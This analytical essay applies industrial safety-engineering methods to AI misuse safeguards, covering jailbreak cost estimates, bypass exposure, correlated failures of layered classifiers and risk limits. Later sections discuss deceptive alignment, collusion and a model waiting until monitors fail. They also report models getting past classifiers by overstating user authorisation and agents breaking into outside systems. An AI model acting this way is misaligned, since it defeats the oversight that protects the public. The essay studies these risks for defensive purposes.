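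A curve for each tester shows how many harmful requests they have fulfilled over time, with partial credit for partly useful answers. When the developer would have banned a tester during the main test, it tells them but leaves their account open so that the search isn't interrupted. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks for a new account. Testers earn more for fulfilling more requests, and should have no financial interest in the model's release.

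The time it takes to defeat the safeguards then goes into what they call an uplift model. If p(t) is an attacker's chance of success after t days and the safeguards cost E extra days, then

p with safeguards (t + E) = p without safeguards (t)

The yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the harm per success, times the average of p over the amounts of time that different attackers are willing to invest. The AI model's uplift is this harm minus the harm that would happen without the model.

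In a hypothetical case, a novice needs 50 days with an unprotected model to complete a plan, and 30% of novices persist that long. Safeguards add 60 days, and only 5% persist for 110 days. If we exclude attacks that would succeed without the model, the safeguards cut successes from 30 to 5 per 100 attempts. That is a risk reduction factor of 6, or a PFD of about 0.17, which is too weak for SIL 1.

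This calculation handles the problem of units well because it counts whole attackers and includes their retries, but its result is still uncertain. To reach a PFD of 0.005, the safeguards would have to add so much time that only 0.15% of novices persisted. Experts would have to estimate how the most persistent one or two novices in a thousand behave, which no classifier test can measure.

Reuse also remains a problem because the uplift model treats attempts as independent. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to learn, the extra 60 days disappear for everybody at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to search the internet and black markets for new methods after release. They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. They also expect the approach to work poorly when a few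 answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the safeguards then have little chance to slow anybody down.

Estimates of what a jailbreak costs have similar limits. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models they give only a lower bound, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts at more than $14,000. These figures cover finding a jailbreak for the first time with FAR.AI's tools, and other people may then get it for free.

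### Treating a bypass as a hidden fault

Another reply accepts that bypasses will happen and measures how long they last. A valve's PFD is the share of time it spends with a hidden fault, and developers can treat a known bypass the same way. If attackers discover two a year and each stays open for 14 days, the safeguards are defeated for

2 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.077

or about 8% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the speed of the repair.

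| Time each bypass stays open | Share of the year | Equivalent range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.16 | too weak for a SIL |
| 14 days | 0.077 | SIL 1 |
| 1 day | 0.0055 | SIL 2 |
| 4 hours | 0.0009 | SIL 3 |

To meet the target of 0.005, a developer with two bypasses a year would have to close each within about 22 hours. The goal is demanding but understandable, and developers get credit for fast repairs as well as strong classifiers. A developer can also shorten the exposure by withdrawing the model, as a plant shuts down when its protection is out of order. Fable 5 was available for three days with the bypass that Amazon found. The exposure would have lasted about three weeks if Anthropic had kept the model online until the new classifier was ready.

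But the share of time is the right measure only if an attack happens at a single random moment. An attacker who keeps trying for six months is much more likely to encounter an open bypass. If the two yearly openings come at random, the chance that at least one overlaps with a 180-day campaign is

1 − e^(−2 × 194 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.65

The 194 days are the length of the campaign plus 14 days for an opening that had already begun when the campaign started. Many attackers would never hear of the bypass, and someone who needs months of help can't get it all in two weeks. The true figure could be well above or below 8%, depending on how attackers work.

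The more serious difficulty is that the developer usually doesn't know when attackers began using a bypass. They may have used it for weeks before a researcher reported it, and a bypass that nobody reports has no end date. An estimate based on reported cases would then be too low, possibly by a lot.

### Security levels based on the attacker

Industry already treats attacks separately from breakdowns. IEC 62443, a series of standards for protecting industrial control systems against cyberattack, has four security levels, none of which is a failure probability. Level 1 covers protection against accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive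 resources and strong motivation.

RAND's scale for protecting AI models from theft works the same way, with attackers ranging from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states running their highest-priority operations at level 5. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, grades attacks in more detail. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires, and by how much knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker needs. The product must resist every attack that scores up to a certain total.

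A similar grade would suit AI safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer could claim that its safeguards hold against this novice for six months, and testers could try to disprove the claim with the same budget. One reproducible success would refute it, even if the tests were not a representative sample.

A grade also puts an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the mix of attackers is known. If 90% of serious actors are novices whom the safeguards always stop, and the other 10% are experts who might always get through, the PFD is at most 0.1. For a limit of 0.005, no more than one serious actor in 200 could be above the tested grade. Police and intelligence services might be able to estimate that proportion roughly, but they would have to revise the estimate whenever AI made novices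 more capable or a new jailbreak made expertise unnecessary.

Control targets based on attacker grades, such as "resists novices", would be easier to test than targets based on failure probabilities, but they would support a weaker conclusion. A developer can't use a grade alone to show that it meets a risk limit, because it can't multiply a grade by a demand rate to estimate how often harm would occur.

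### The data that developers would need

For the hidden-fault calculation, developers would have to record the following for every serious bypass:

- the model and safeguard versions on which it works, which they can establish by trying it on earlier versions
- when someone first found it, when the developer heard of it and when a fix passed a retest
- how severe it was, and the time, skill and money it took to find
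- how many separate people used it and what they obtained

Developers would also need to publish tests that found nothing, including the hours spent, because a list of bypasses can't be turned into a rate without the total effort. They could pool results across versions only if the safeguards were the same or they showed that any change made little difference.

Very little of this is public. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the largest developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper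 sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Where programmes do exist, confidentiality agreements keep most findings out of any shared record. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without the company's consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks allows publication once the timing is agreed. Developers also grade submissions themselves, even though serious findings embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from documenting such problems at all.

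They propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the organisations that have coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would collect reports, grade them by one published standard, warn every affected developer and publish the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the authors have a professional interest in the subject. The proposal is still sensible, and the clearinghouse could publish the statistics without revealing the jailbreak methods. More reporting also has some official support. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think bounty programmes could help, as disclosure has for ordinary software.

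A clearinghouse would still miss attackers who succeed and tell nobody. Developers could estimate how many attackers go undetected by hiring people to behave like attackers on ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who monitor misuse. If the staff notice 60 of 100 testers and find 30 real cases in the same period, there were probably about 50 real cases in total. Real attackers may hide better than testers, so the developer should treat 50 as a minimum.

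## Whether AI safeguards count as independent layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), classifiers that check requests and answers are now standard on frontier models, because training a model to refuse isn't yet reliable enough on its own. OpenAI adds offline detection of misuse, and a developer's staff may review suspicious accounts by hand. If these were independent protection layers, a developer could reach a combined PFD of 0.005 by multiplying the much higher PFDs of the individual safeguards.

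In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same situations. In the second case, nine of the safeguards would add no protection.

### Which probabilities a developer may multiply

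Suppose a developer tests refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring separately, and they fail against 30%, 5% and 30% of attackers. Multiplying gives

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0045

which just meets the target of 0.005. But the classifier matters only for attackers who have already got past refusal training, and these are probably more skilled than average. If the classifier fails against 30% of them, the result is

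0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

This is six times worse, and it falls in the range for SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. The rule that holds for any three safeguards A, B and C is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

If one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely, the calculation has to multiply these conditional probabilities rather than the separate test results. The figure for account monitoring needs the same correction. If monitoring misses 60% of the people who have got past both other safeguards, the product rises to 0.054, twelve times the original estimate.

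The 5% in the example must also have come from an unrepresentative test with easier attacks. If 30% of attackers get past refusal training and the classifier fails against 30% of those, it fails against at least 9% of all attackers. Even if 5% were correct for all attackers, the classifier could fail against up to 17% (0.05 ÷ 0.3) of those who get past refusal training. The product could then be as high as 0.015, more than three times the estimate.

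Safeguards can fail together without having any part in common. Suppose two safeguards each fail against 1% of amateurs and 50% of experts, and one attacker in ten is an expert. Each safeguard fails against 5.9% of attackers overall, so multiplying the two rates puts the chance that both fail at 0.0035. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, about seven times higher, because experts account for nearly all the cases where both fail. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites an older result by Eckhardt and Lee about ordinary software, which showed that independently written programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others.

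Multiplying the PFDs of individual safeguards is tempting because it requires far fewer trials than testing the safeguards in combination. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a developer could support a PFD of 0.1 for each of three safeguards with 30 failure-free trials per safeguard, or 90 in total. Supporting the combined figure of 0.001 directly would take about 3,000.

Developers can estimate conditional probabilities with less work by testing each safeguard on the attempts that got past the one before it. In the example, 300 of 1,000 attempts might get past refusal training, 90 of those past the classifier and 27 of those past account monitoring. Only testing the safeguards together shows how often they all fail on the same attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers evaluate safeguards both individually and as integrated systems.

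### What the safeguards share

The table applies LOPA's simple rule to a typical stack of safeguards. Under this rule, safeguards that share a component count as one layer. In the assumed stack, the developer builds its classifiers from its own models, writes one policy on what to allow, and sends flagged conversations to one review team.

| Safeguards | What they share | How both could fail |
|---|---|---|
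| Refusal training and input classifier | Base model, policy, the request itself | A disguised request looks harmless to both |
| Refusal training and output classifier | Base model, policy | The policy wrongly treats a subject as harmless |
| Input classifier and output classifier | Base model, training data, policy, staff who build them | The training data leave out a kind of misuse |
| Refusal training and account monitoring | Policy, the account's risk rating | A wrong rating also makes refusals too lenient |
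| Either classifier and account monitoring | Policy, the classifier's flags | Monitoring gets no signal about what the classifier missed |
| Refusal training and human review | Policy | Reviewers apply the same mistaken rule |
| Either classifier and human review | Policy, the classifier's flags | Reviewers never see unflagged conversations |
| Account monitoring and human review | Account records, staff | One overloaded team falls behind on both |

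The simple rule would count the whole stack as a single layer, which may be too strict. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* describes independence as often infeasible in complex, interdependent systems, and HSE's allowance for "sufficient" independence could apply. But the developer would have to supply the detailed analysis for every pair of safeguards.

Published systems do use a shared base model. Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku models to protect Claude Opus 4. In a white paper on layers of protection, McDermid and colleagues at the University of York warn about this kind of arrangement, in which the same model guards itself. The guard could then share the model's blind spots.

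Developers sometimes have good reasons to link safeguards. OpenAI makes its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. This should stop more misuse, but an attacker who avoids a high rating also faces fewer refusals. Analysts can't credit the rating and the refusals as separate layers in a LOPA without accounting for that link.

Two classifiers can even form a single layer by design. In Anthropic's two-stage system, anything the cheaper detector misses never reaches the stronger classifier. Suppose the detector misses 2% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of those it receives. The system then misses

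0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

or about 7%, whereas multiplying the two figures would give 0.1%. The arrangement saves computing power and avoids false alarms, but the two stages are like the sensor and valve of one safety function, which fails if either part fails. The same goes for reviewers who see only flagged conversations.

### Tests of layered safeguards

Yang tested the multiplication argument on software agents, AI systems that take actions such as deleting a database. Four language models judged each proposed action, and a program checked the action's text against 174 fixed patterns. The test set contained 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

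| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. By Yang's stricter count, any two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for the fixed rules combined with one judge.

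Using judges from different companies barely helped. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to about 1.3 layers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

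The fixed rules worked well in combination with other safeguards, but they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar field that included cloud services. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed 20% fewer actions by the stricter count. A stack that also had three judges stopped no additional actions, because the judges already caught those cases. Improving one safeguard's test score may therefore not make the whole stack safer.

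Yang also shows how easily a developer could count human review twice. One judge often returned "review", which refers the action to a person. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral counted as a success, and 9.8% if it didn't. A developer that enters 0.014 as this judge's failure probability has already assumed that a human will stop every dangerous action referred to them, so it can't also count human review as a separate layer.

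These results are stronger evidence that language-model judges are partly redundant than that fixed rules are independent of them. Yang detected no link between the rules' failures and the judges', but there were too few joint failures to establish independence. Nobody in the experiment tried to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

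Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attacks designed against each safeguard. They tested seven safeguards on two older open models, and express the chance that two safeguards both fail on the same input as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and ρ is 0.34, the median for Yang's pairs of judges under the more lenient count, both fail 4% of the time instead of 1%. Adding the second safeguard still more than halves the failures, so correlation is no reason to leave it out.

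The safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests did not fail independently, but the cause is unclear. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so replacing a safeguard with one that works differently may not remove the correlation.

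Alotaibi and Ahmed also used tests of individual safeguards to estimate how often the whole stack would fail. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimate was lower than the failure rate they measured by attacking the complete stack. Results for a single safeguard also depended on the attack. With a separate guard model in place, one kind of attack succeeded 3% of the time and another 19%. They cite an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues in which a layered defence that stopped ordinary attacks failed against one designed to target it.

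### When the AI system is the hazard

So far, the danger has come from people misusing a model, but OpenAI also plans for a model that takes unauthorised actions even when no user intends harm. LOPA treats this behaviour as the initiating event and credits a safeguard only if it works regardless of that event. Training meant to make the model behave therefore gets no credit once the model has misbehaved, just as the alarm in Beedle's vessel got none because it was part of the failed level control.

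A monitor built from the same model may deserve no credit either. Dung and Mai list collusion between AI systems as a possible shared failure, along with deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. They think early, strong deceptive alignment could undermine five of the seven safety methods they examined, though their analysis is theoretical and they call it exploratory. Suppose training, a monitor and a limit on the model's network access each have a PFD of 0.1, which gives a product of 0.001. If the model has hidden aims that defeat both the training and the monitor, those two PFDs become 1 and the product rises to 0.1.

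An AI system that knows about its safeguards might behave better during a test or wait to misbehave until a safeguard is out of service, which steam in a pressure vessel can't do. Such behavior would invalidate the calculation even if the safeguards were fully independent.

Suppose two monitors each miss what the model does in 10% of hours, at random and independently. Both miss it in 1% of hours, so a harmful action at a random moment has a 1% chance of going unseen. But a model that can tell when both monitors are failing can wait for such an hour, and it has about a 95% chance of getting at least one within 300 hours.

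Models already work around safeguards occasionally. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some even rarer ones occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. That figure can't be used as a failure probability, because it includes only the cases the monitoring caught.

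OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems during a test of hacking ability. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the incident affected parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If safeguards run on infrastructure that an agent can attack, one break-in could disable several of them.

OpenAI then built tests with decoy targets to see whether its models would do this again. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none, a large improvement. However, a model might leave a decoy alone because it recognises it as one, so a developer would also need evidence that the model mistook the decoys for real targets.

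### Accidents in which no component fails

LOPA assumes that an accident happens because something breaks and the layers meant to stop the accident also fail. Safety engineers who take a systems-theory approach object that accidents can also arise from how parts interact, even when none has broken. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) look for such accidents at an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents.

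At this company, a monitor reviews the agent's work after each session, and a person must approve the code before it goes into use. The monitor's warning may arrive after the person has approved the code. This can happen even when both work as designed, so a table listing a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for each would not show the problem.

The human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code. Carlucci and colleagues expect even careful reviewers to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code on its own merits. If so, the reviewer is less independent of the agent than they appear on an organisation chart.

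A third problem is that one set of policies controls the agent's permissions, the monitor's alert thresholds and the rules for human review. Under pressure to work faster, staff may make small, reasonable exceptions to all three. The safeguards then weaken together, although none has broken down. A beta factor could represent this shared cause, but only after someone had noticed it.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these problems. As Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains, analysts work in four steps:

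1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands and the feedback.
3. They ask of every command whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out how each dangerous case could come about.

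Carlucci and colleagues consider a case in which the command to shut down an AI agent comes only after the agent has done harm. The alert may have waited in a queue, or the staff may have recognised the danger but needed several approvals. The remedy is a faster procedure, which a team looking for failed components could easily miss.

STPA can also take little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, so it shows that STPA works on complex software but not that it prevents AI catastrophes.

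But STPA doesn't produce a probability. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found because they lack data on how often each would occur. Different analysts could draw different diagrams of the same company. A developer that used only STPA could improve its safeguards but couldn't tell whether they met a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

Mylius and Carlucci et al. both present STPA as a complement to existing tests of models. It can complement LOPA in the same way, since LOPA needs a list of causes but includes little guidance on finding them. STPA findings can also correct entries in a LOPA table. Carlucci et al. question whether a published monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast an agent acts. If an agent can do the harm in five minutes, a monitor with that delay has a PFD of 1 for that row, however accurate it is.

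### Layers with the best case for separate credit

Safeguards outside the developer's control are the strongest candidates for independent layers. A company that screens DNA orders uses its own staff and checks the order and the customer rather than the conversation with the model, so it can catch an attacker whom every classifier missed. The developer would still have to give the screening less credit for reducing risk if its model could help people evade it.

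For AI agents, the best candidates for independent layers are limits that ordinary software enforces, such as blocking network access or withholding passwords. These don't depend on a language model's judgement, and Yang's results for fixed rules are encouraging. But the developer must run them on systems the agent can't change and test them against an agent that is trying to get around them.

Identity checks on new accounts are also promising, because they rely on documents or payment details instead of the text of a request. Human review deserves separate credit only if reviewers choose some conversations themselves, see the original material and can act before the harm is done. Otherwise, it is part of the safeguard that sends reviewers the cases.

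Refusal training and the classifiers should normally count as one layer, with a PFD measured by attacking them together. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, may be a partial exception. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes seem to pick up different signals than external classifiers do, and that combining the two works better than using either alone. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe that was good at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts blocked none of the prompts that attackers had adapted to it.

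Developers can also avoid some of the problem by making the model itself less dangerous. McDermid and colleagues' white paper includes a hierarchy of controls, which in workplace safety puts removing a hazard first, then substituting something safer, engineered barriers, procedures and finally protective equipment. For a model, removing the hazard could mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If this works, an attacker who defeats every classifier still gets little help.

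Suppose refusal training and the classifiers, tested together, fail against one attacker in 20. To reach a PFD of 0.005, the developer needs another layer that stops nine in ten of the attackers who get through, so it has to test that layer on those attackers.

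## Setting a risk limit for extreme harm

The target PFD of 0.005 depends on an invented tolerance of one attack in 10,000 years. A tolerance a hundred times stricter would require a PFD of 0.00005. Failure data can't determine the right tolerance, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to accept and who gets to decide.

### Who sets the limits in other industries

In some of the most dangerous industries, the regulator sets the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The offshore limit on losing a main safety function is often once in 10,000 years.

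These limits have different units, so they can't be compared directly. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one such failure in a century. A hundred offshore installations that each lose a main safety function once in 10,000 years would also have one loss in a century.

A limit for AI must also specify whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each keep to a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 years, society could still face one per 1,000 years. No single developer can control that total, but a regulator could set a limit on it and divide that limit among them.

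*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the tolerability of risk as a social and political question that involves who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led to the safety regulator's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the regulator decides what risks are tolerable. People seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and by one judgement the tolerable risk of being killed by a self-driving car is a hundredth of that from a human driver. The public might therefore not accept aviation's limit for AI.

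### Why limits tighten as deaths rise

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between many small accidents and one large one. Suppose a plant is near a town of 10,000 people, and each resident has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it. That averages one death a century. The deaths could happen one at a time, or a single accident could kill the whole town once in a million years on average. Each resident's risk is the same in both cases.

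Societal limits therefore depend on how many people an accident kills. Many people want the tolerated frequency to fall faster than the number of deaths rises, partly because hospitals that can treat ten casualties a week may be unable to treat 500 at once. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish between harms a society can recover from and permanent ones, and human extinction would be permanent.

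These limits become very low when extended to extreme harms. Suppose society tolerates an accident with at least one death once in 1,000 years. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, society would tolerate an accident with at least a million deaths once in a billion years. If it falls with the square of that number, the interval becomes 10¹⁵ years, far longer than the age of the universe. No test could show that a developer met such a limit. For harms this large, society has to decide more directly whether to allow the activity at all.

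### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show compliance by other means, and the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which, when the Code came out, meant models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025).

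Developers that sign the Code must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they develop, release or use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also use risk estimates to define the tiers but don't have to, according to the measure quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues note that such an estimate can be a word like "moderate" or a range of probabilities and damage in euros. A developer therefore seems able to follow the Code without stating a tolerated frequency.

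The Code also requires a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests did not bring out its full capabilities, or people get around its safeguards or switch them off. In the misuse example, a developer could allow a factor of 2 for later improvements, 2 for weak tests and 3 for circumvention. The combined factor of 12 would lower the permitted PFD from 0.005 to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 range. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave such margins out.

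California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law holds developers to their own commitments instead of a common limit, it may encourage them to make those commitments vague.

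### What developers' frameworks say

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. No developer described how it set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance.

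The paired thresholds were also weak. No developer scored above 10% for numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. Targets for security against theft were sometimes much clearer, and Google DeepMind linked its capability levels to RAND's security levels. It also received the highest score, 50%, for explaining why its paired thresholds would keep the remaining risk acceptable, but no developer showed that meeting the control target would keep the risk below a stated tolerance.

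xAI did publish numerical thresholds. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, xAI's model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The limit of 1 in 20 looks like a PFD of 0.05, but it applies to a benchmark and not to the requests that determined attackers would choose. The institute adds that xAI linked its thresholds neither to specific threats nor to specific safeguards.

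The scores deserve some caution. The assessment covers what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. SaferAI based its criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the assessment. A developer that manages risk differently could therefore score badly. But anyone can check, without relying on the scores, whether a framework states an accepted probability.

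Some frameworks have since changed. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

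For example, a model might be able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep its own classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. This is a kind of control target, but it is based on an older product rather than a limit on risk.

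Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) writes on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but neither the capability thresholds nor the rules for the reports include a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. Readers might therefore learn the company's estimate of the risk but not what level would stop a release.

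### Absolute and marginal limits

Anthropic says it made the change because the world may become less safe if one careful company pauses while competitors continue with weaker safeguards. This reasoning leads some developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to existing risk. If a competitor already offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, a new model may add almost no risk, and even very weak safeguards would then meet the limit.

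The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this approach can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten models could raise the total to about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), even if every developer keeps to its limit. A fixed limit prevents this, but the Forum warns that it could hold back careful developers if others accept lower standards.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against risk creep. When the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies partly on a marginal argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. When Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it also promises to delay development if necessary, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes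 its lead is significant. These are useful checks on one company's reasoning, but they can't keep the combined risk from all developers below a fixed level.

### When no safeguard is reliable enough

The more capable model in the misuse example would lead to an attack once in ten years without safeguards. If society tolerates one in a million years, the permitted PFD is

0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001

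This is the lowest target IEC allows for a single electronic safety function. Supporting it would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, by the 3 ÷ n rule. If each trial were a 30-hour attempt by a skilled attacker, testing would take nine million hours, or a year of full-time work by about 4,500 people. The developer couldn't change the safeguards during testing without weakening the evidence.

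Adding a second layer doesn't solve the problem. Two independent layers with a PFD of 0.003 each would have a combined PFD of 0.000009. But if 1% of each layer's failures came from a shared cause, those failures alone would result in a PFD of 0.00003, three times the permitted value.

At this point, process engineers stop looking for a better safeguard and change the process. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard, for example by removing flammable material, or else to mitigate it. A fire suppression system mitigates the hazard, but its possible failure is a new hazard. For an AI model, the equivalent of changing the process is to reduce how often the catastrophe would happen without safeguards. The table assumes that removing dangerous knowledge and restricting access to vetted users each reduce that frequency a hundredfold.

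| Model and access | Catastrophes a year without other safeguards | Permitted PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Full capability, open to the public | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Dangerous knowledge removed, open to the public | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Full capability, vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Dangerous knowledge removed, vetted users only | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Model not built | 0 from this developer | none needed |

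With both changes, the remaining safeguards would need to stop only nine in ten attackers. However, the hundredfold reductions may not multiply, because someone who can pass as a legitimate biologist probably already knows a lot of biology and would lose little if the model lacked that knowledge.

Removing a capability from a model is also harder than removing a tank of gas. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that several different abilities could each be enough to help someone engineer a pathogen. One is practical knowledge of biology, but a model that learns new skills easily or plans and delegates well might manage without it. They add that tests show only the minimum a model can do, so a developer could overestimate how much capability it had removed. Practical knowledge of biology may also be valuable for finding new drugs.

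Restricting access to vetted users still leaves the risk of theft. If thieves stole the model once in 1,000 years and caused a catastrophe in one theft out of ten, theft alone would cause 0.0001 catastrophes a year, a hundred times the tolerance. Insiders are also a threat. For systems that could automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendations call for controls on employees, including the chief executive.

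A developer could also keep the model for internal use. Under its 2025 framework, Meta must not release a model that provides significant help towards a catastrophe, and must stop development if the model could uniquely enable one and the risk can't be mitigated. But an unreleased model can still be stolen or cause harm inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how developers decide on internal use.

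If none of this is enough, the remaining option is not to build the model. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting deployment. The conditions are often loose. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on its commitment to halt, and xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

Abandoning a model also doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar one. A chemical company that gives up an unsafe process has less reason to worry about this, because its competitors in the same country must meet the same regulations. A common risk limit would give AI developers similar assurance, at least where the regulator had authority.

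### Whether to put numbers on extreme risk

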